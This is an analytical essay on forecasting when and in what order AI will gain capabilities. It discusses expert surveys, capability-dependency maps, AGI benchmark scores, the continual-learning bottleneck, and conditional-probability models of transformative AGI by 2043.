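In each of these three surveys, respondents put the automation of all occupations decades later than the automation of all tasks, an order that cannot be right. AI Impacts asked some respondents when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. At any date, the chance that all occupations are automatable should be at least as high as the chance that all tasks are.

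| Survey | Even chance of every task | Even chance of every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap also appears in the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates, so the curve fitting didn't create it. Among respondents who saw fixed years, the typical answer gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task within 40 years, but only a 10% chance of doing every occupation within 50 years. Different people answered the two questions, so individuals didn't necessarily contradict themselves, but random assignment should have made the groups' beliefs similar. The task forecasts contain a similar but smaller inconsistency, since respondents expected machines to beat people at every task in 2047 but to solve a Millennium-type problem only in 2050.

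Grace and colleagues treat the gap as a framing effect to the extent that the two questions describe the same event, but they also offer several ways it might be justified. One is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That could justify some gap, but around 2050 the combined forecasts gave roughly a 50% chance for tasks and 20% for occupations. To explain the whole difference, respondents would have had to put the chance of a disruption that stopped progress at about 60%.

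Perhaps respondents pictured physical work for occupations but only mental work for tasks. Or they may have estimated when workplaces would adopt AI, although they were instructed to consider only feasibility. Either explanation would make the individual answers more sensible, but it would also mean that at least one of the headline dates is not a forecast of what respondents were asked to predict.

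The order of the questions may matter most. Before estimating the date of full automation, respondents in the occupations group estimated when four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last. This draws attention to the slowest case, which comes much later than a typical one. The answer for "every task" also depends on the slowest case, but that question doesn't prompt respondents to think of the hardest task.

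Extrapolating from past progress favors the earlier date. The survey asked people how far their own research area had moved towards human-level performance since they joined it, and Grace and colleagues extended each answer in a straight line. The median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is closer to the 2023 forecast for every task (24 years) than to the forecast for every occupation (93 years). The comparison is loose because general human-level AI might require more than the median area to reach human level.

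Adamczewski prefers to combine both questions, which gives a median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103. This avoids picking whichever date suits an argument, but the two sets of answers are still inconsistent. That matters for forecasting an order, because a change in wording can move a milestone's predicted date by more than most of the gaps between milestones.

### Two accounts of which tasks fall first

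Respondents seem to have relied on the simplest account of the order, which is that AI learns tasks in the order in which people find them difficult. They put laundry before the Putnam contest and research mathematics last. When they named an occupation likely to be among the last automated, the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Farming, construction and repair work were not among the top five.

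In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests but struggled to perceive and move as well as a one-year-old. This is known as Moravec's paradox, and the usual explanation is evolutionary. Natural selection refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things well without noticing the effort. Abstract reasoning is recent and people are rather bad at it, so it is easier for a machine to match them.

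Erdil combines this idea with first-principles estimates of difficulty. The human brain can learn any cognitive task that people perform, so the resources it uses are enough for those tasks. It runs on roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person reaches the age of 30 after about 10⁹ seconds, so 10²⁴ operations and the data a person takes in during that time are enough for training. By 2025, developers could already supply this much computation and data for most tasks, but they lacked a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. The basic design of the brain's algorithm must fit in the genome, at under 100 megabytes.

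Erdil expects AI to reach human level first on tasks where it has the largest advantage in data and the smallest disadvantage in algorithms. The order also depends on how easy it is to obtain reward signals, the feedback used in training to mark success or failure. A computer can test a program or check a formal proof in seconds and repeat this millions of times. Checking whether a robot has folded a shirt takes minutes of real time, and a novelist may wait a year to learn whether a book sells. For these reasons, Erdil argued in March 2025 that requiring scientific skill makes a task more exposed to automation, whereas an influential study of language models had treated it as making a task less exposed.

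All three ideas can be tried as crude sorting rules on the eleven tasks that were open in October 2023.

- **Difficulty for people.** Laundry comes first, because almost anyone can do it. The jobs of trained workers follow (the website, the fine-tuning, the security patch and the wiring). After them come feats for the very best (the song, the novel, the contest, the race and the theorems), and the problem that had defeated everyone comes last.
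- **Moravec's paradox.** The laundry, the wiring and the race come after everything else.
- **Erdil's factors.** The six coding and mathematics tasks, with plentiful data and cheap checks, come before the other five.

Each rule leaves tasks within a group unordered, so it predicts fewer pairs than the survey did.

| Order | Pairs right | Score | Score if AI met the song and novel tasks in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
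| The 2023 respondents | 22 of 40 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Difficulty for people | 16 of 29 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Moravec's paradox | 16 of 18 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Erdil's factors | 28 of 28 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Difficulty for people predicts the order poorly, mainly because of laundry and wiring. The other two rules predict it well, and which of them is more accurate depends on the song and the novel. The race counts against Moravec's paradox because it is purely physical, yet machines managed it before two creative tasks that need no body. Erdil's factors can explain this, since a stopwatch gives an exact reward that is easy to measure, and a simulated robot can practise running far more easily than handling cloth. The score for Erdil's factors stays at 28 of 28 if the race is moved into the first group.

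These scores make both rules look better than they are, because anyone who sorts the tasks in late 2026 already knows which ones AI can do. Erdil did not publish a ranking of the survey's tasks, and other readers could apply the same factors differently. An earlier attempt to work out which tasks are easy for computers shows how such reasoning can go wrong. In 2013 an influential economics paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne tied automation to whether a programmer could write explicit rules for a task and whether success was measurable. Systems that learn from data made explicit rules unnecessary. Measurable success did matter, but because it makes training easier.

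Difficulty for people is still useful for predicting the order of tasks within a single field. Among the six coding and mathematics tasks, it predicts an order for seven pairs, and all seven predictions were correct. Websites and security patches came before research mathematics, and the contest came before the Millennium problem. Difficulty for people fails as a predictor between fields, where a forecaster has to consider what data and feedback an AI can get.

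## An expert map of the capabilities needed for human-level AI

The AI Impacts surveys collected dates without reasons. Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, then at the universities of Oxford and Cambridge, objected that surveys show how much experts disagree about when a capability will arrive, but not why they disagree or what would change their minds. They collected experts' reasons instead of dates, and proposed mapping which capabilities would enable which others on the way to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), their term for AI that matches an average adult on the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. They presented a first version of the map in *Canaries in Technology Mines*, a 2020 workshop paper, and revised it a year later in *Artificial Canaries*.

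### From limitations to warning signs

The method starts with interviews about the limits of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. A machine-learning researcher can describe where everyday methods fail, and a psychologist can name human abilities that machines lack. Cremer and Whittlestone advise against asking experts directly for milestones towards HLMI, because nobody is trained to answer that. The interviewers instead turn each limit into a milestone. If an expert thinks deep learning cannot reason about causes, for example, causal reasoning becomes a milestone.

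Next, experts from different fields meet in small groups and draw arrows between the milestones. The organisers merge the groups' maps and hold a vote on any remaining disagreements. In the 2020 version, every arrow marks a soft prerequisite.

Finally, the experts count the arrows leaving each milestone. Reaching a milestone with many outgoing arrows should make many others possible, so they call it a "canary", after the birds miners used to detect bad air. The 2021 version adds bottlenecks as a second kind of canary. Cremer and Whittlestone cite training methods for many-layered networks as a precedent, since these arguably led to unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition all at once.

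Researchers can also apply the method to narrower questions. In a hypothetical example about election manipulation, interviewers ask people who run online political campaigns what holds them back. Suppose they answer that voters leave a chat once they realise they are talking to a bot. Language experts would then map the skills a more convincing bot needs, and regulators would watch the skills that the others depend on.

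### A three-node example

The 2020 map is a fuzzy cognitive map, a causal graph in which every node has a state between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully present). Each arrow can have a weight for how strongly one node influences another, and when a node changes, the nodes that depend on it change too. Cremer and Whittlestone did not assign weights or run a simulation, but a small example with invented weights shows how a simulation would work.

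Take three milestones from their map: abstract representations (R), flexible memory (M) and continual learning (C). An arrow of weight 0.8 runs from R to M, and one of weight 0.5 runs from M to C. A simple rule sets the next state of M and C to the weighted sum of the states that feed into them, capped at 1:

x_i(t+1) = min(1, Σ_j w_ji x_j(t)),

where x_j(t) is the state of node j at step t and w_ji is the weight of the arrow from j to i. R has no incoming arrow, so the analyst sets its state by hand. With R at 0.5, M settles at 0.4 and C at 0.2. Suppose a breakthrough then raises R to 1.

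| Step | R | M | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| One step later | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Two steps later | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The improvement affects memory first and then continual learning. Steps on the map have no fixed length, so the map shows the order but not whether the wait is a month or a decade.

Adding up influences also makes it hard to represent a strict prerequisite. If a third arrow of weight 0.3 runs directly from R to C, then C reaches 0.3 even when M stays at 0. To make M indispensable, the analyst would need a different rule, such as taking the smallest input instead of the sum.

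### The trial with 25 experts

Cremer interviewed 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020, before OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. Fourteen worked in machine learning or another part of computer science. The rest came from psychology, animal cognition, philosophy, mathematics, neuroscience and engineering. One question was what deep learning would never be able to do. The answers produced a list of 34 milestones, ranging from grammar to conscious perception. The 2021 map singles out three capabilities:

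- **Representations that allow variable binding and disentanglement.** Variable binding means attaching a symbol to something learned so that it can be reused, like x in algebra. Disentanglement means separating an observation into its components. Cremer and Whittlestone expected these abilities to underpin grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.
- **Flexible memory.** This is the ability to store knowledge, recognise when it applies and reuse it. They expected it to help AI learn continually, learn from changing data, reinterpret old data, draw analogies and act in "brittle" environments, where rewards are unclear or come late.
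- **Positing unobservables.** This means using concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or a person's intentions. They thought it depended on concept formation and in turn supported causal reasoning.

The experts supplied the milestones, but Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map's arrows themselves and called the result "far from definitive". The 2020 version named only two canaries, and the version a year later added a third, although the interviews were the same. The choice of canaries therefore depends a good deal on who draws the map and when.

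The number of arrows counted for flexible memory also depends on how finely the list of milestones is divided. Cremer and Whittlestone kept each expert's wording and acknowledged that some milestones might be the same problem under different names. "Continual learning" and "learning from dynamic data" look like the same problem, but each adds an arrow to the count.

### Eight milestones in late 2026

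*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides much of the evidence for comparing the map with later AI. It reports scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) on tasks adapted from human intelligence tests. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) adds results from other benchmarks. The table gives the status of eight milestones and whether the prerequisite Cremer and Whittlestone described for each one came first.

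| Milestone | Status in late 2026 | Described prerequisite | Did it come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | Met by 2025 | None described | |
| Mathematical reasoning | Met by 2025 | Representations | Cannot tell |
| Analogical reasoning | Met in text by 2025 | Flexible memory | Only if memory within a session counts |
| Positing unobservables | Partly met by 2025 | Concept formation | Cannot tell |
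| Causal reasoning | Too vague to judge | Positing unobservables | Cannot tell |
| Flexible memory | Depends on the definition | Representations | Cannot tell |
| Continual learning | Not met | Flexible memory | Only if memory within a session counts |
| Acting in brittle environments | Not met on the nearest test | Flexible memory | Only if memory within a session counts |

Reading and mathematics show the clearest gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5. In reading, GPT-4 lost marks on long documents because it had a small context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. GPT-5 got full marks. In mathematics, GPT-4 scored 4 out of 10 and GPT-5 scored 10. By October 2025, the best models had also reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires proofs.

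The nearest test for analogies is a set of visual puzzles called Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the solver works out the rule behind a pattern. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models did worse than most people when shown the pictures, but better than most when given the same puzzles in words. The evidence on unobservables is also mixed. GPT-5 got full marks for working out what other people know, such as whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a sealed can are mouldy. But the milestone also included number, and image models had long struggled to count objects.

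Causal reasoning is too loosely defined to score. Cremer and Whittlestone describe it as the ability to "detect and generalise from causal relations in data", and two tests that fit this definition give very different results. Hendrycks and colleagues test common sense with questions such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, and GPT-4 had full marks for common sense in 2023. But in October 2025 the best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether events in a video were physically possible.

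Brittle environments are almost as loosely defined. The closest test is ARC-AGI-3, which puts models in unfamiliar environments that take many steps to solve. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Both were leading models earlier in 2026 but have since been replaced by newer ones.

The first canary, representations, has a worse problem because it describes what happens inside a network, so nobody can date its arrival by watching what AI does. Inferring its arrival from the fact that AI can now do mathematics assumes that the arrow from representations to mathematics is correct. It also means recognising the canary only after its consequences have appeared, which is too late for a warning.

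The 2021 paper describes 11 arrows in words, and most involve at least one capability whose arrival nobody can date. Three can be checked: those from flexible memory to analogies, continual learning and brittle environments. If holding information within a session counts as flexible memory, GPT-4 had it by 2023 and all three pairs are in the right order. If memory has to last between sessions, analogies came first, so that pair is in the wrong order. The other two pairs then can't be scored, because neither capability in either pair has arrived. The map's pairwise order score is therefore 3 out of 3 under the first definition and 0 out of 1 under the second. Even the wrong pair would not refute a soft prerequisite, since progress in memory might still have helped. Testing the arrows properly requires measuring how skills develop in real models, as some later experiments have done.

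### A list of ten components

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI with mental abilities at least as broad and strong as an educated person's. They divide these abilities into ten components using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which psychologists developed from a century of research on how people's scores on different tests correlate. Each component counts for 10% of the total score, and an AI that scored 100% would be AGI.

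| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

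This list is easier to check than the 2021 map because each component comes with example tasks. For long-term memory storage, an evaluator might ask a model for the name of someone it met yesterday, or tell it to format a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. But the list has no arrows to show which abilities depend on which. Hendrycks and colleagues say the abilities depend on one another (advanced mathematics, for example, also needs on-the-spot reasoning), but the score simply adds them up.

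They warn that adding up the ten scores can mislead. A model that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero. That seems too harsh for models that can do so much, but it would be the right kind of score if every important task needed every component. Choosing between the two averages therefore means making an assumption about how much tasks depend on each component.

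The tests may also measure something different in machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that evidence from people cannot show whether an adapted test measures the same ability in an AI. It also raises the question of whether test conditions are comparable when models differ in their memory, tools and prompts. This matters most for memory. A model that saves notes to a file and reads them the next day might pass the balance-sheet test, and evaluators would have to decide whether that counts.

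Khoja, who co-authored the definition, worked with Hiscott to sort the list's remaining gaps by the size of advance each needed: ordinary engineering, a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, or a shift as large as the one that produced modern language models. They thought ordinary engineering would probably close every gap except long-term memory storage, which needed a breakthrough. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on his article with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had increased his confidence.

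A crude extrapolation gives a similar date. The total rose 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a straight line through those two scores reaches 95% in about August 2028. However, the other nine components can contribute at most 90 points, so a model cannot pass 95% without earning more than half the marks for long-term storage. Both models scored zero on that component, so extending its trend never reaches that level, and a forecaster has to judge when researchers will find a new approach. Vision does have a trend to extend, since scores on part of a spatial reasoning benchmark rose from 43.8% to 70.8% in 15 months, against a human average of 88.9%.

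### Whether continual learning is the bottleneck

Hendrycks and colleagues call long-term storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck on the way to AGI. Most writers discuss it as continual learning. A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed after release, so the model starts each session with no memory of the last unless someone supplies it. Training the model further on new material can teach it new things, but it tends to lose old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

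The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has been the best-known advocate of the bottleneck argument. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* recounts that in June 2025 Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would not be solved within a few years. It adds that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed. Patel had tried using language models for short writing tasks and rated the models 5 out of 10. The low score bothered him less than his inability to coach them. An employee who starts at that level improves with feedback, but a user can only keep rewording a model's instructions.

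In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel argues that AI cannot do whole jobs as well as people if it can carry only text files from one session to the next. Patel compares this usual workaround to teaching the saxophone to a line of students, each of whom tries to play, writes down some notes and leaves. The next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the notes and tries in turn. The notes are a poor substitute for practice, however many students take a turn.

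Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also observes that AI companies were paying for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. There would be little point in teaching a model each of these skills beforehand if it could soon learn on the job as people do.

That argument can also support the opposite conclusion. If companies can teach enough skills in advance, a model may have less to learn on the job. The AI newsletter Interconnects argues that AI doesn't have to learn the way people do, and treats the problem as giving models the right context and memory. The same objection, that AI can reach a capability by a different route, refuted Hofstadter's claim about chess. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested training models to learn better within their context, and perhaps updating their weights while they are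 in use.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They call long context windows a "capability contortion", a strength used to hide a weakness, and argue that the approach takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest adding a small module whose weights keep changing as the model gains experience. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic about the underlying science and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton and Javed have founded a company to build agents that keep learning, so they have a stake in that being true. The cure also still has to work in a large general-purpose model.

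The events of 2026 suggest that even research mathematics does not require continual learning, the ability of a model to keep learning from one month to the next. In January the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the middle of the year, after AI had proved dozens of theorems, the blog judged its prediction wrong, though the case later turned out to be more ambiguous. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known open problem in algebra.

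This is consistent with Patel's claim, which was about whole jobs. A mathematical problem can be stated in full at the start, and a computer can check the proof. But much of an employee's usefulness comes from unwritten knowledge of one workplace, picked up over months. The ARC-AGI-3 scores also support Patel, since they suggest that models still learned unfamiliar environments badly. The bottleneck may therefore matter for some milestones but not others, including some that most people would have ranked as harder.

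A fair test would give several months of work to models that learn continually and to equally capable models that rely on notes. If the models using notes did the whole job as well as people, continual learning would not be a hard prerequisite, even if it helped.

### Where to look, not when

Cremer and Whittlestone gave no dates and would object to being judged on them. They say that causal maps are more useful for exploring possible futures than for predicting a single one. They aimed to make experts' hidden assumptions explicit and help governments choose what to monitor. They thought the realistic alternative was for individual scholars to make such choices ad hoc, which they expected to go wrong more often.

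The memory canary supports this defence because it directed attention to an important problem. Five years before Patel's saxophone analogy, the map singled out memory and continual learning from 34 candidates, and they were still among the main gaps in 2026.

The map was a poor guide to which capabilities would arrive first. It had no arrow from flexible memory to mathematical reasoning, so a government watching memory for signs of change would have had no warning of the advances in mathematics. The canary, or early warning sign, that was supposed to precede mathematics was the one that nobody could observe. Cremer and Whittlestone recommend a low threshold for calling something a canary because they consider a missed advance worse than a false alarm, but a low threshold helps only if people can tell when the canary has arrived.

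Cremer and Whittlestone also accept that the map should eventually be judged by its predictions, and say that the only way to measure the method's accuracy is to try it and follow what happens. Such a trial would need a panel of experts who draw the arrows themselves, and milestones defined clearly enough to date. The 2024 reprint of their paper still lists it as future work.

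## A chain of ten conditional probabilities for AGI by 2043

Cremer and Whittlestone drew arrows between capabilities but gave no dates or probabilities. A forecaster can get a probability from a dependency model by setting a deadline, listing everything that must happen before it, and estimating how likely each item is. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry in an essay contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy, and estimated the probability at 0.4%.

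"Transformative AGI" here means roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. An AI that outperformed every scientist but cost thousands of dollars an hour would not qualify, nor would a cheap one that could not do physical work.

### Ten steps and their product

The probability of several events all happening is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

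and so on for longer chains. Each probability assumes that the earlier events have happened. The table shows the ten steps, with the product so far in the last column.

| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| Invent a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Cut the cost of running AGI below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
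| Invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Massively increase production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| Avoid derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% | 0.67% |
| Avoid derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| Avoid derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| Avoid derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.40% |

The low estimate comes mostly from the technological steps. Even if nothing could derail progress, the probability would be only 1.1%. The step concerning the cost of running AGI lowers the estimate most, and if that step were certain, the final figure would rise to 2.5%.

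Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think people who give a single probability for AGI tend to picture the path on which it arrives. In their view, listing the steps corrects this mistake by making forecasters consider the many futures in which only some steps succeed, such as one where people invent the right algorithms but running them costs $500 an hour. Psychologists have documented a related error, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story to be more likely than one of its parts.

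Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add that getting above 10% seems to require unreasonably high probabilities. But the product is very sensitive to its inputs, so a forecaster who is moderately too pessimistic about every step will greatly underestimate the final probability. For example, halving the chance of failure at every step, so that 60% becomes 80% and 16% becomes 58%, raises the result from 0.4% to 12%.

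### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, argued in a 2016 Facebook post that people who use such chains usually arrive at probabilities that are too low. He called this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination by listing six stages and giving each a 50% chance. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump 74%. Trump went on to win the nomination.

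Yudkowsky blames three habits. People fail to condition each stage on the success of the earlier ones, they treat optional stages as necessary because they overlook other routes to the outcome, and they prefer middling probabilities. Because of the third habit, anyone can make an event look nearly impossible by splitting it into enough stages. The market's 74% for Trump's last two stages required something like 90% for one and 80% for the other, which a forecaster worried about overconfidence would hesitate to give.

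A small example shows how much conditioning matters. Suppose AGI requires five steps, each with a 50% chance. If the steps are independent, all five succeed with probability 0.5⁵, or 3%. Now suppose instead that the world is equally likely to be fast, with each step 90% likely, or slow, with each step 10% likely. Each step taken alone still has a 50% chance, but the probability that all five succeed is

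(0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵) / 2 ≈ 30%.

The next table shows where the extra probability comes from.

| Step | Chance that the world is fast, given earlier successes | Chance that this step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 89% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 90% |

A single success is strong evidence of a fast world, so it raises the probability of the second step to 82%. A forecaster who knew about conditioning but raised the later steps only to 60% would get 6.5% for the whole chain, less than a quarter of the correct answer. Yudkowsky thinks people often adjust too little even when they know the rule, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs less than seeing it happen.

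His harshest criticism was of Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he had left out other routes because they seemed much less likely. One commenter still objected that Kaufman's numbers missed a connection. They gave about a 3% chance that freezing and storage would go well, but if that happened, cryonics had probably become a large and successful industry, which would also make someone more likely to develop a way to revive people. Such connections are hard to think through for about 30 probabilities.

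The method is sound, and the formula is a basic rule of probability. On Kaufman's Facebook page, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a series of forecasting tournaments, recalled that its best forecasters used multi-stage estimates all the time. Kaufman asked for more examples of how well such estimates had worked before anyone called them a fallacy. That seems fair, since one surprising election is weak evidence about a method's general accuracy.

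### Were the numbers really conditional?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection. They say that each probability assumes success at the earlier steps, and that some would be far lower otherwise. They also applied the framework to 2100 and got 41%, so a chain of ten steps does not have to produce a tiny number. The geometric mean of the ten probabilities is 91% for 2100 and 58% for 2043. Sanders, who works at OpenAI, also gave a rough guess of 3% by 2053.

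The 2100 version shows that they were willing to give high probabilities, but it doesn't show that they conditioned each step enough on the earlier ones in the 2043 version. Checking that requires looking at the individual steps.

**Learning faster than humans (40%).** If someone invents the algorithms in 2038, AGI has only five years to learn nearly every human job. Sanders thinks the slow part is collecting data in the real world, because developers must deploy a system, see what happens, retrain it and deploy it again. The main example is self-driving cars, whose developers could not simulate traffic perfectly and so spent years running fleets with human supervisors.

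However, this step assumes that the previous one has succeeded, so algorithms can already learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computation. The slow development of self-driving cars is limited evidence about this step because it largely happened without such algorithms. A teenager learns to drive in tens of hours, and an AI that learned half as efficiently could share its experience across thousands of copies. The 40% estimate looks too low if the algorithms arrive by 2030, but it may be too high if they arrive in 2041.

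**Chips and power (46%).** This probability is conditional on AGI that learns quickly, costs less than $25 an hour and has good robots to control. Investors would then have an enormous incentive to build chip factories and power stations, and robots could help with the construction, which suggests a high probability. The counterargument is that AGI cannot speed up production of the chips needed to create it. Only its forerunners can help, such as narrower AI or human-level AI that is still expensive, and factories take years to build even with help.

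How much chip and power production must grow also depends on how the earlier steps succeeded. If a billion human equivalents each needed 1 kilowatt, they would use about 30% of the electricity the world now generates. At 100 watts each, they would use 3%. A forecaster has to average over such cases, and 46% is a defensible average. The claim that the probabilities are properly conditioned is therefore more convincing for chips and power than for learning.

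The objection about other routes has less force here than it had against Hofstadter's claim about chess, because the definition rules out many shortcuts. AI that costs more than a human worker does not count, however it was built. But some steps can compensate for one another. Better AI can work with clumsier robots, and more efficient AI needs fewer chips. Multiplying the probabilities is wrong in such cases. If success depended on the sum of five quantities, each equally likely to land above or below its average, the sum would have about an even chance of being above its own average, whereas multiplying the five probabilities would give 3%.

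The derailment steps have a similar problem because a delay matters only if AGI would otherwise arrive shortly before the deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count only wars that would push AGI past 2043. A war that delayed AGI by three years would do that if AGI were otherwise due in 2042, but not if it were due in 2035. Their 70% probability of avoiding such a war is reasonable if AGI would otherwise arrive just before the deadline, as they expected, but too low if it would arrive early.

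### What had happened by late 2026

Nobody can settle the final forecast until 2043, but four of the steps already have some evidence.

Running costs have fallen much faster than the chain seemed to require. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought this step needed software and hardware together to become at least 100,000 times more efficient, or about 78% more efficient each year for 20 years. In March 2023, OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-4 to read a million tokens (word fragments). By July 2024, it charged 200 times less ($0.15) for GPT-4o mini, which was nearly as good on many tests. This comparison somewhat overstates the progress, because newer systems use many more tokens per task, and no system can yet do nearly all human work at any price. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also thought the brain does far more computation than the 10¹⁵ operations a second that Erdil assumes, which explains part of the disagreement.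 Even so, the 16% probability that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave this step now looks too low.

Chip production also supports a higher number. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, reported data-centre revenue of about $15 billion for the year to January 2023 and $115 billion for the year to January 2025. But the power supply to data centres would still have to grow much more. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, a twentieth of what the billion 1-kilowatt workers above would need.

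In 2025 the Chinese company Unitree announced a small humanoid robot priced at about $6,000, so the "cheap" part of the step looks achievable. Quality is further behind, since robots have not clearly managed the laundry and wiring tasks in the AI Impacts survey. This evidence does not suggest that 60% was too low.

Learning speed depends on the kind of task. Models went from making mistakes in school mathematics to proving new theorems in about three years, much less time than a person needs. Computers can check mathematical work quickly and with little compute, a condition Sanders thought most jobs would lack. Progress has been slower where a model has to learn by acting, as scores under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 suggest.

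Raising the probability for the running-costs step to 80% and for the chips-and-power step to 70%, with the other steps unchanged, increases the total from 0.4% to about 3%. A much higher total requires more optimism about algorithms, learning, robots or derailment, where the evidence is weaker.

The outcome may not show clearly which forecasters were right. If transformative AGI has not arrived by the end of 2043, a forecast of 0.4% will get a logarithmic score of 0.004 and a forecast of 10% will get 0.11, where lower is better. The scores would differ substantially only if AGI did arrive, at 5.5 and 2.3. Forecasters who want evidence sooner need to find earlier events that help predict whether AGI will arrive by 2043.

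### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) developed conditional trees to look for such events. Forecasters start from a distant outcome and ask which earlier events would most change their probability of it. They estimate how likely each event is, and how likely the outcome is with and without it. A tree allows for routes that nobody has listed, because an event that doesn't happen only changes the probability of the outcome, whereas a failed step in a chain reduces it to zero.

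A good indicator must be reasonably likely as well as important. Suppose a forecaster gives an outcome a 5% chance. An event with a 20% chance of happening would raise that to 13%, and its absence would lower it to 3%. The average change is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2, or 3.2 percentage points. An event that would raise the forecast to 50%, but has only a 0.1% chance of happening, would change it by about 0.09 points on average. FRI's value of information measure is more elaborate but follows the same logic.

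*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes FRI's trial of the method, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023. The distant outcome was human extinction caused by AI before 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasting. They asked for events that were at least 10% likely and would significantly change the interviewee's estimate, then turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds.

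The researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

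| Question | Source | Share of the maximum possible value of information |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people in a country of basic freedoms or assets | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Researchers succeed in aligning superhuman AI | Platforms | 0.28% |
| AI passes a particular version of the Turing test | Platforms | 0.27% |

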